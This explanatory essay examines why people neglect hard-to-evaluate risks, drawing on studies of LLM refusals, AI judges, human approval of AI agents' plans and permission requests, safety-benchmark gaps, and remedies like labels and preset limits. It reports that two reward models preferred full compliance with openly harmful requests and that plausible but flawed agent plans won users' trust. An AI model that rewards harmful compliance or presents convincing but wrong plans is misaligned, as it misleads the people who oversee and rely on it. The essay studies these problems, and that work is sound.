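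Real conversations provide better evidence about what people do after a refusal. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse one user's request and answer a nearly identical request from another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared such users in public records of conversations with 15 models. Refused requests are usually riskier than answered ones, and comparing nearly identical requests separates the effect of the refusal from that difference in risk.

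Thirteen comparisons, each covering one model in one set of conversations, were precise enough to interpret. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4, from March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect.

These users saw only one answer, so a refusal can affect behavior even when there is no other answer to compare it with. The method assumes that users with nearly identical requests are otherwise alike. It also shows only whether they continued, not why. A frustrated user may try the same request again, which counts as continuing, and Kireyev thinks this happened often with one of the models. Another user may leave because they see no point in asking again. Neither response shows how much the user cared about safety.

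### AI judges

Developers also use language models in place of people to judge answers, but these models are inconsistent too. In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's ratings of single answers disagreed with its rankings of pairs 58% of the time, about as often as people's did. Only 8.9% of the pairs were outright reversals, because GPT-3.5 produced so many ties. Some ties arose because the researchers counted a pair as equal if GPT-3.5 changed its preference when they swapped the order of the answers. In a further test, GPT-4's ratings and rankings disagreed half the time. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that AI judges rated ethical refusals higher than human users did, but found no such difference for technical refusals. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models and GPT-4o on single answers, and most favored refusals more when the user's motive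 was malicious. But they often gave the lowest scores to partial compliance, the kind of refusal that people liked best, and two of the reward models preferred full compliance with openly harmful requests whatever the motive. Replacing human judges with AI judges can therefore give safety more weight, but how much depends on the model.

### Approving an agent's plan

An AI agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions, so a person who approves its plan accepts the consequences. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examines how people's involvement in planning and execution affects their trust in an agent and the quality of the result. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation.

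Taking part helped people repair weak plans and correct mistakes during execution, so the agent often did better. It also took a lot of mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions and sometimes made the plan worse. Most importantly, it did not teach people when to trust the result. He et al. suggest plausible plans led people to trust the agent when it was wrong.

This finding could reflect trust, evaluability or both. A reader can easily see whether a plan's steps are clear and in a sensible order, but it's harder to see that one of them will fail. Someone who can't judge whether the plan will work may rely on how convincing it looks. The plan's clarity then influences the decision, just as a torn cover influenced the price of a music dictionary.

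The six tasks involved different levels of risk, but comparing them cannot isolate the effect of risk, because tasks such as paying a bill and booking a flight also differ in familiarity, complexity and the number of things that can go wrong. To measure how much weight people give to risk, researchers would have to vary the risk of the same plan and keep everything else the same.

Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a prototype for studying this kind of oversight. The user and the agent work on the plan together (co-planning), and the system asks for the user's approval before sensitive actions (action guards). The developers evaluated the prototype with standard tasks, simulated users, interviews or observations of real users, and safety tests. These methods can show whether people can use the controls and whether the system resists certain failures, but not which attributes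 of a plan determine whether people approve it.

Neither of these projects was designed to test how people respond when the same plan's risk is presented in different ways, so they can't show whether a manager who sees "1 in 1,000" in an AI-written plan will react to it, or whether a second plan would help. For now, predictions rest on research on medical treatments, chemical plants and consumer products.

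Agents also ask for permission to take single actions, such as deleting a file. Developers can count how often users approve, which gives large-scale evidence about real decisions. But a high approval rate does not by itself show that people ignore risk. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 200 of them dangerous. A careful user who rejects all 200 and 3% of the harmless ones approves 9,506, or about 95%. A careless user who rejects 5% of requests at random approves 9,500, which is also 95% but includes about 190 of the dangerous ones.

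Researchers could tell these two users apart by their approval rates for dangerous requests, but they could not tell from those rates why the careless user said yes. The table shows what they might look for to distinguish four possible reasons.

| Reason for approving a risky request | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Haste | People decide quickly, overlook cost and duration as well as risk, and do better with more time |
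| Habit | People approve more readily after a long run of requests, whatever the next one asks for |
| Trust | People approve more requests from a system with a good reputation, even when the requests are identical |
| Risk that is hard to evaluate | People respond to cost and duration, but respond to risk only when they have something to compare it with |

Suppose the hospital manager rejects Plan A when its price doubles, but approves it whether the chance of data loss is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The manager is clearly reading the plan and willing to reject it, so haste and habit are unlikely explanations. If the manager starts to distinguish the two risks after learning what is normal for such a project, low evaluability probably explains why the manager ignored the difference before. If not, the manager may trust the system to have dealt with the risk, or may care less about it than about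 the price.

A person who has approved fifty harmless requests has learned that requests are usually harmless, which is a sensible inference but also the start of a habit of approving them. They can compare a new request only with ones that turned out well. This experience may make an unusual request easier to notice if it looks different, but harder to notice if the danger lies in a detail, such as which folder the agent will delete.

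### Choosing between models

A buyer choosing a model to write plans can usually compare models' abilities, because almost all leading developers report results on tests such as SWE-bench, which measures programming. They report far fewer results on tests of safety and fairness, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index.

According to the trade publication AI News, most entries in the Index's table of safety and related tests are empty. Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model with results on more than two of the tests. GPT-5.2 is the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, which measures how well a model resists attempts to obtain harmful help, so a buyer couldn't use the table to compare models on that test. Developers have since released newer models, so the entries may be out of date.

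If buyers behave like the people who gave extra weight to the test both students had taken, they will rely more on ability and less on safety than they intend to. But the Index records what developers publish, not how buyers choose a model. Buyers may also stay with a supplier out of habit, or trust a well-known developer without looking for test results.

A buyer who reads only the announcements of new models will mostly see scores for ability. HELM Safety and AILuminate, two sets of safety tests that Stanford HAI discusses, allow comparisons between models, and their results can fill some of the gaps in developers' reports.

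Public rankings such as LMArena's create a different problem because they combine everything voters like or dislike into one score. Movva and colleagues recalculated the ranking after reversing votes that seemed to favor unsafe answers over refusals. The scores of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to raise its expected win rate against a previously evenly matched rival from 50% to about 66%.

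Someone who picks the model at the top of the original ranking may therefore be choosing against refusals without realizing it. They haven't dropped safety from their decision, because the score never showed it separately. The recalculated ranking isn't neutral either, because it assumes the reversed votes were wrong. That assumption is good when the winning answer gave dangerous instructions, but weaker when a model refused a harmless request.

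Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena votes to model how refusal policies affect different models' market shares. Their analysis covers both which answers people prefer and whether they make risky requests at all, since people may not take every kind of request to every model. Applying such results to the market means assuming that people choose a model for regular use on the same basis as they vote on single answers. That may be reasonable for someone who uses a chatbot for entertainment. But a hospital that needs a model to handle patient records has more reason to value a refusal, because it would suffer the consequences if the model agreed to a dangerous request.

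Complete safety results would let buyers compare models on safety as easily as on programming, but a comparison only shows which model did better. If one model refused 97% of harmful requests in a test and another refused 94%, a hospital choosing between them could see that the first complied with half as many. The hospital still might not know whether a 3% failure rate is acceptable for a system with access to patient records, or whether the test resembles how it would use the model.

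## How can a hard-to-evaluate attribute be kept in the decision?

A remedy for low evaluability may not work against prominence. A hospital that can't tell whether a 3% failure rate is acceptable needs help judging the figure. A manager who understands a risk but always takes the cheapest plan needs a different kind of help, because a clearer number won't change the choice. Most remedies can also give an attribute more weight than it deserves.

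### Labels such as "good" and "poor"

Labeling a number with a word such as "fair" or "good" saves readers the work of judging what it means. Ellen Peters and colleagues tested this in four experiments on health decisions, reported in *Bringing meaning to numbers* (2009). When they added boundary lines and labels to graphs of quality-of-care scores, people used the scores more, and those with weaker number skills relied less on their current mood, which was unrelated to the quality of care.

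Tiede, Bjälkebring and Peters (2022) describe two of these experiments in *Numeracy, numeric attention, and number use in judgment and choice*. In one, people rated a hospital from its scores on three indicators. The labels led them to use the scores more and to concentrate on the more relevant indicators. Every score was between 0 and 100, but that range doesn't show how real hospitals score.

In the other experiment, people chose between two health plans that were about equally popular when described only by numbers. Adding labels to the numbers made the plan with an attribute in a better category significantly more popular. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the boundary between the categories is meaningful. Tiede and colleagues give the example of a boundary at 75%, which makes a score of 74% "fair" and a score of 76% "good" although they are nearly the same.

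Suppose the hospital labels any chance of data loss above 1 in 5,000 "high". Plans with chances of 1 in 4,900 and 1 in 5,100 get different labels, though their expected losses differ by only $400. The 1 in 4,900 plan gets the same label as Plan A, even though their expected losses differ by almost $40,000.

People with weaker number skills may be most affected by a badly placed boundary. In Tiede and colleagues' experiments, people with stronger skills relied more on the numbers rather than the labels when choosing products such as dishwashers. But labels can help people who struggle with numbers. In a field study that Tiede and colleagues cite, traffic-light labels on a menu helped people with weaker skills consume fewer calories, while numbers alone worked for people with stronger skills.

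In *Making sense of uncertainty*, Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues (2012) found that labels describing uncertainty as high or low had a similar mix of benefits and drawbacks. The labels drew attention to uncertainty that people might overlook in a complex display of numbers. But some participants gave the labels so much weight that they made choices that conflicted with their own values. Participants also answered questions about specific possible outcomes better when they had numerical ranges, which is a good reason to keep the number beside the label.

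Whoever sets the boundaries influences the result. Medicare, the US health program for older people, compared hospitals with each other to give them star ratings. The agency warned that one star doesn't mean a hospital will provide poor care, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Medicare Based Hospital Star Rankings Released amid Controversy*. *Rating the Raters*, which evaluates four major hospital rating systems, notes that such systems often conflict and that there is no gold standard for building one.

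A usual range is just as easy to manipulate, even if it is accurate. An adviser who wants Plan A approved could compare it with moves by inexperienced contractors, whose risks might reach 1 in 100, while an adviser who opposes it could use only specialist firms, whose risks might never exceed 1 in 5,000.

### Translating an attribute into a goal

A car's fuel use can appear as gallons per 100 miles, dollars per year or a greenhouse gas rating. In *Translated Attributes as Choice Architecture*, Ungemach, Camilleri and colleagues (2017) call these translated attributes because all three express the same underlying feature. They argue that a translation can remind people of a goal they aren't thinking about and show them which option serves it.

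In one experiment, 320 Americans made nine choices between a cheaper car and a more fuel-efficient one. They saw each car's price and one or two measures based on its fuel use, which sometimes included a greenhouse gas rating. When the rating was shown, people with stronger environmental values were more likely to choose the efficient car. Without it, their environmental values did not predict their choices.

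A second experiment, with 761 people, suggests that the rating worked as a reminder rather than new information. People who saw the greenhouse gas rating understood its connection with fuel cost no better than people who saw gallons per 100 miles, and this understanding barely correlated with their choices. The efficient car cost $4,200 more and saved $2,775 in fuel over five years, so choosing it meant paying $1,425 for lower emissions.

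For the hospital, "data loss" could be translated into the number of patients doctors would have to treat without a medical history if the records disappeared. This should matter most to a manager who already cares about patients but thinks of data loss as a computer problem.

In the first experiment, people also chose the efficient car more often when they saw two translations instead of one, and this effect did not depend on their environmental values. Some may simply have counted the rows in which each car was better, which is a worse reason for translations to influence them. Ungemach and colleagues call steering people this way potentially a "trick".

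Emphasizing one goal can also draw attention away from another. People who saw the greenhouse gas rating said they had considered the environment more (2.95 out of 5, compared with 1.81) and the cost less (3.78, compared with 4.20).

### Comparing options side by side

In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012) tested joint evaluation as a way to reduce bias in hiring. Students acting as employers learned how candidates had scored in one round of an arithmetic or word-search task. The employers earned $1 for each correct answer their candidate had given in a second round. They could choose a candidate they were shown or draw one at random from a group whose average first-round score was 10.

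The employers saw candidates who had scored either 10 or 9. Some employers saw one candidate, while others saw a man and a woman with different scores. The table shows how often they chose two of the candidates for the arithmetic task.

| | Man who scored 9 | Woman who scored 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who saw one candidate | 65% | 44% |
| Employers who saw both | 3% | 57% |

Across both tasks, about 51% of employers chose the weaker candidate in separate evaluation, compared with 8% in joint evaluation. Employers who relied on gender used an attribute that did not reliably predict how well candidates did in the second round.

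Employers who saw two candidates had three options instead of two, but random choice would have reduced the share only from 50% to 33%. Risk aversion may explain some of the remaining drop. An employer might prefer a known 9 to a random draw, then switch when a known 10 is available. More risk-tolerant employers were indeed less likely to take a candidate they saw.

Low evaluability was probably not the main problem in this study, because every employer knew the average score was 10. In a smaller control experiment, 110 employers each saw one average candidate's second-round score, which would determine their pay. In arithmetic, 35% of those shown a man hired him, and 41% of those shown a woman hired her. In the word search, the rates were 55% and 56%. The groups were too small to rule out a modest bias, but the result suggests that people rely less on stereotypes when they have the figure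 that determines the outcome. When there is no second plan for comparison, finding a more relevant figure may help.

### When comparison exaggerates a difference

Comparing two options can make a difference between them seem more important than it will be once a person lives with one and no longer sees the other. Hsee and Zhang (2004) called this distinction bias. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments with 824 people.

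In one study, people imagined selling different numbers of books. Those who saw the scenarios together predicted a larger difference in happiness between selling 80 and 160 books, or 160 and 240, than people who considered only one scenario each. Seeing the scenarios together did not exaggerate the difference between selling none and selling 80, because selling none is easy to evaluate without a comparison.

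The other experiment involved copying and pasting 10 or 25 positive or negative words. Comparison did not consistently make people overestimate the difference in happiness, so the support for distinction bias is mixed. The book scenarios were also hypothetical, so they show that comparison changes people's predictions, but not which predictions would be right.

If the bias is real, it could affect how the hospital manager sees the duration of the two plans. Nine days looks much longer than five in a table, but staff who have only experienced the nine-day move may hardly mind the extra four. Under Plan A, the records survive 999 times out of 1,000, so the manager will probably never notice any benefit from choosing the safer plan. But the extra safety is still valuable because it can prevent a rare and very expensive loss.

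The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in a 2018 paper that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliably better. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, a blog post about the paper, explains why. People may ignore an important attribute in separate evaluation because they can't judge it, and in joint evaluation they may give too much weight to an attribute that is easy to compare but has little effect on their lives.

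Most people don't know whether they could hear the difference between the two distortion ratings in the CD-changer study. If they couldn't, the students who saw one model and offered more for the extra disc capacity were paying for something useful, while those who saw both were paying for a difference they couldn't hear.

In another of Sunstein's examples, one candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanor conviction, and another would create 1,000 jobs and has no convictions. The second candidate got higher ratings from people who saw only one candidate, but people who saw both preferred the first. Which group judged better depends on how much the conviction reveals about how the candidate would behave in office, and people can't learn that by comparing the candidates.

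Expertise reduces the problem but does not always remove it. Inexperienced baseball card traders who saw only one package would pay more for ten valuable cards than for the same ten plus three less valuable ones. Their preference reversed when they saw both packages. Experienced traders showed the same reversal, but it was weaker.

Sunstein also points out that sellers can exploit both modes. A seller who shows one product can emphasize a strong attribute that buyers can judge and include a weak one that they can't. Plan A, with its low price and unexplained risk, fits this description. A seller who shows two products can invite buyers to compare them on an attribute that sounds important, whether or not it matters.

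Sunstein's argument is a good reason not to assume that joint evaluation is always correct. But sometimes there is enough information to tell whether joint or separate evaluation leads to the worse mistake. In the hospital case, people who evaluate the plans separately can completely miss the $45,000 benefit of Plan B's lower risk.

### Asking for the trade-off first

If managers have to state a rate of exchange before choosing, they can't ignore either side of the trade-off. The hospital could ask, "What is the most we would pay to reduce the chance of data loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000?" A manager who accepts the $50 million figure should answer $45,000. If each day costs $5,000, Plan B's higher price and extra days total $30,000, so Plan B is worth it.

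People may not act on their answer to such a question. Most participants in the experiments by Slovic and by Persson and colleagues still followed the prominent attribute after a matching task, but they were choosing between options they had made equally attractive, so the experiments don't show what people do when their earlier answer clearly favors one option. Putting the manager's $45,000 next to the $30,000 would at least make any contradiction obvious.

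A manager who answers in dollars may give too much weight to price because price is also in dollars, an effect called scale compatibility. The hospital can check for this by also asking how much extra risk the manager would accept to save $10,000. At $50 million per loss, the answer should be 1 in 5,000. If the two answers imply very different values for the records, neither is reliable enough to use yet.

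Focusing on numbers can also lead people to neglect considerations that have none. The behavioral scientist Katy Milkman calls people's attraction to numbers "quantification fixation". In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Numbers Drive Behavioral Decision Making*, she warns that it can backfire when options have similar scores, such as two job candidates with nearly the same grades, because other factors should often decide the choice. If two hospital plans had total expected costs of $35,000 and $36,000, the staff's experience with each supplier might matter more than the $1,000 difference.

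### Setting a limit before seeing the plans

A minimum requirement deliberately uses elimination by aspects. When chance determined the order of the aspects, the manager sometimes picked Plan A without considering data loss. If the hospital always first checks whether the chance of data loss is below 1 in 5,000, it rejects Plan A every time. This works even if price is the manager's prominent attribute, as long as the manager can't waive the requirement.

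The experiments on labels, translations and hiring did not test limits of this kind, so the argument for them depends mainly on how elimination works. Like any cutoff, they ignore differences between options that pass and reject an option that narrowly fails.

A sensible limit depends on what is at stake. If the hospital will accept an expected loss of at most $10,000 per move, and losing the records would cost $50 million, the limit is $10,000 divided by $50 million, or 1 in 5,000. Repeated risks may require a stricter limit. A manager who will approve 100 independent plans and wants to keep the chance of any disaster below 1% needs a limit of about 1 in 10,000 for each plan.

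Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to choose a number that suits a favorite plan. A manager who has already seen Plan A's price could decide that 1 in 500 is strict enough. But if no plan meets the limit, the hospital has to look for another plan or relax the limit, and someone should then have to explain the choice.

### Proposals for government lawyers

Delaney and Slovic suggest ways for US government lawyers to keep humanitarian aims in decisions where national security seems to be the prominent attribute. They focus on lawyers partly because lawyers are involved at every level of government and their professional rules allow them to advise on moral and political questions as well as the law.

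They propose five steps:

- Lawyers state which person or institution they are advising.
- They put advice about humanitarian interests in writing, in a separate part of the memo.
- Agencies create a panel that lawyers can consult in confidence about ethical concerns.
- Lawyers and officials build habits and procedures around the values behind the law.
- They redesign meetings, for example by displaying the ban on torture or having people write down their preferred policy before the discussion.

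Some of these changes affect only salience. A photograph of refugees on the wall may stop officials from forgetting them, but it doesn't help anyone judge how many lives would justify a given military risk. A written section estimating how many people an intervention could save would come closer to doing that.

Delaney and Slovic also consider appointing an expert to argue for humanitarian values in meetings with the president. They recognize that other officials might then leave those values entirely to the advocate and think only about security. An administration could also cite the advocate's presence as proof that it had taken humanitarian interests seriously when it had not.

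Delaney and Slovic reject presenting humanitarian aims as security aims, even though security is a goal officials already hold. A lawyer could argue, for instance, that avoiding torture protects captured American soldiers. But Delaney and Slovic expect officials to find the security case for obtaining intelligence easier to defend, so the lawyer's argument would keep attention on security and still lose. Ungemach and colleagues' greenhouse gas rating worked differently, because it reminded people of a separate environmental goal instead of presenting environmental benefits as another way to save money.

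Delaney and Slovic did not test their proposals. They wrote that the precise benefits can't be known without studying the settings in which officials make these decisions. The closest evidence is a workshop that Gregory, Harstone and Slovic held with ambassadors and experienced policymakers, described in *Improving Intervention Decisions to Prevent Genocide* (2018). Using a framework that set out the benefits, risks and trade-offs of different interventions made the participants' deliberations clearer and more relevant, but that doesn't show that the framework would change a real decision or improve the result.

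### Rewriting the data-loss line

The hospital could combine several of these remedies in its two plans. The table is an illustration. Its format is untested, and the usual range it shows is invented.

| Information about data loss | Plan A | Plan B | Effect it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| Usual range of 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500, with 1 in 3,000 typical | Three times the typical risk | Less than a third of the typical risk | Low evaluability in separate evaluation |
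| Expected cost | $50,000 | $5,000 | Rounding a small risk to zero, and difficulty comparing it with price |
| Limit of 1 in 5,000, set in advance | Over the limit | Within the limit | Prominence of price or duration |

A manager who sees only Plan A can now tell that its risk is unusually high. The expected cost, which is more than twice the plan's price, shows that the risk is worth worrying about, which the range doesn't show. The limit stops a manager who still looks only at price from approving Plan A. Comparison scenarios like those Kunreuther and colleagues used could make the probability more meaningful.

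The added rows all restate or judge the same probability. If people count rows, as some of the car buyers may have done, they could give data loss too much weight. Putting everything on one line might reduce this, but could also make the line easier to skip.

The expected cost is only as accurate as the $50 million estimate used to calculate it. If each extra day costs $5,000, Plan B is better only if losing the records would cost more than about $33 million. The limit also depends on that estimate. If the loss would cost only $5 million, a maximum expected loss of $10,000 gives a limit of 1 in 500, and both plans pass. A hospital that kept the old limit would pay $10,000 more for Plan B and wait four extra days to reduce its expected loss by $4,500.
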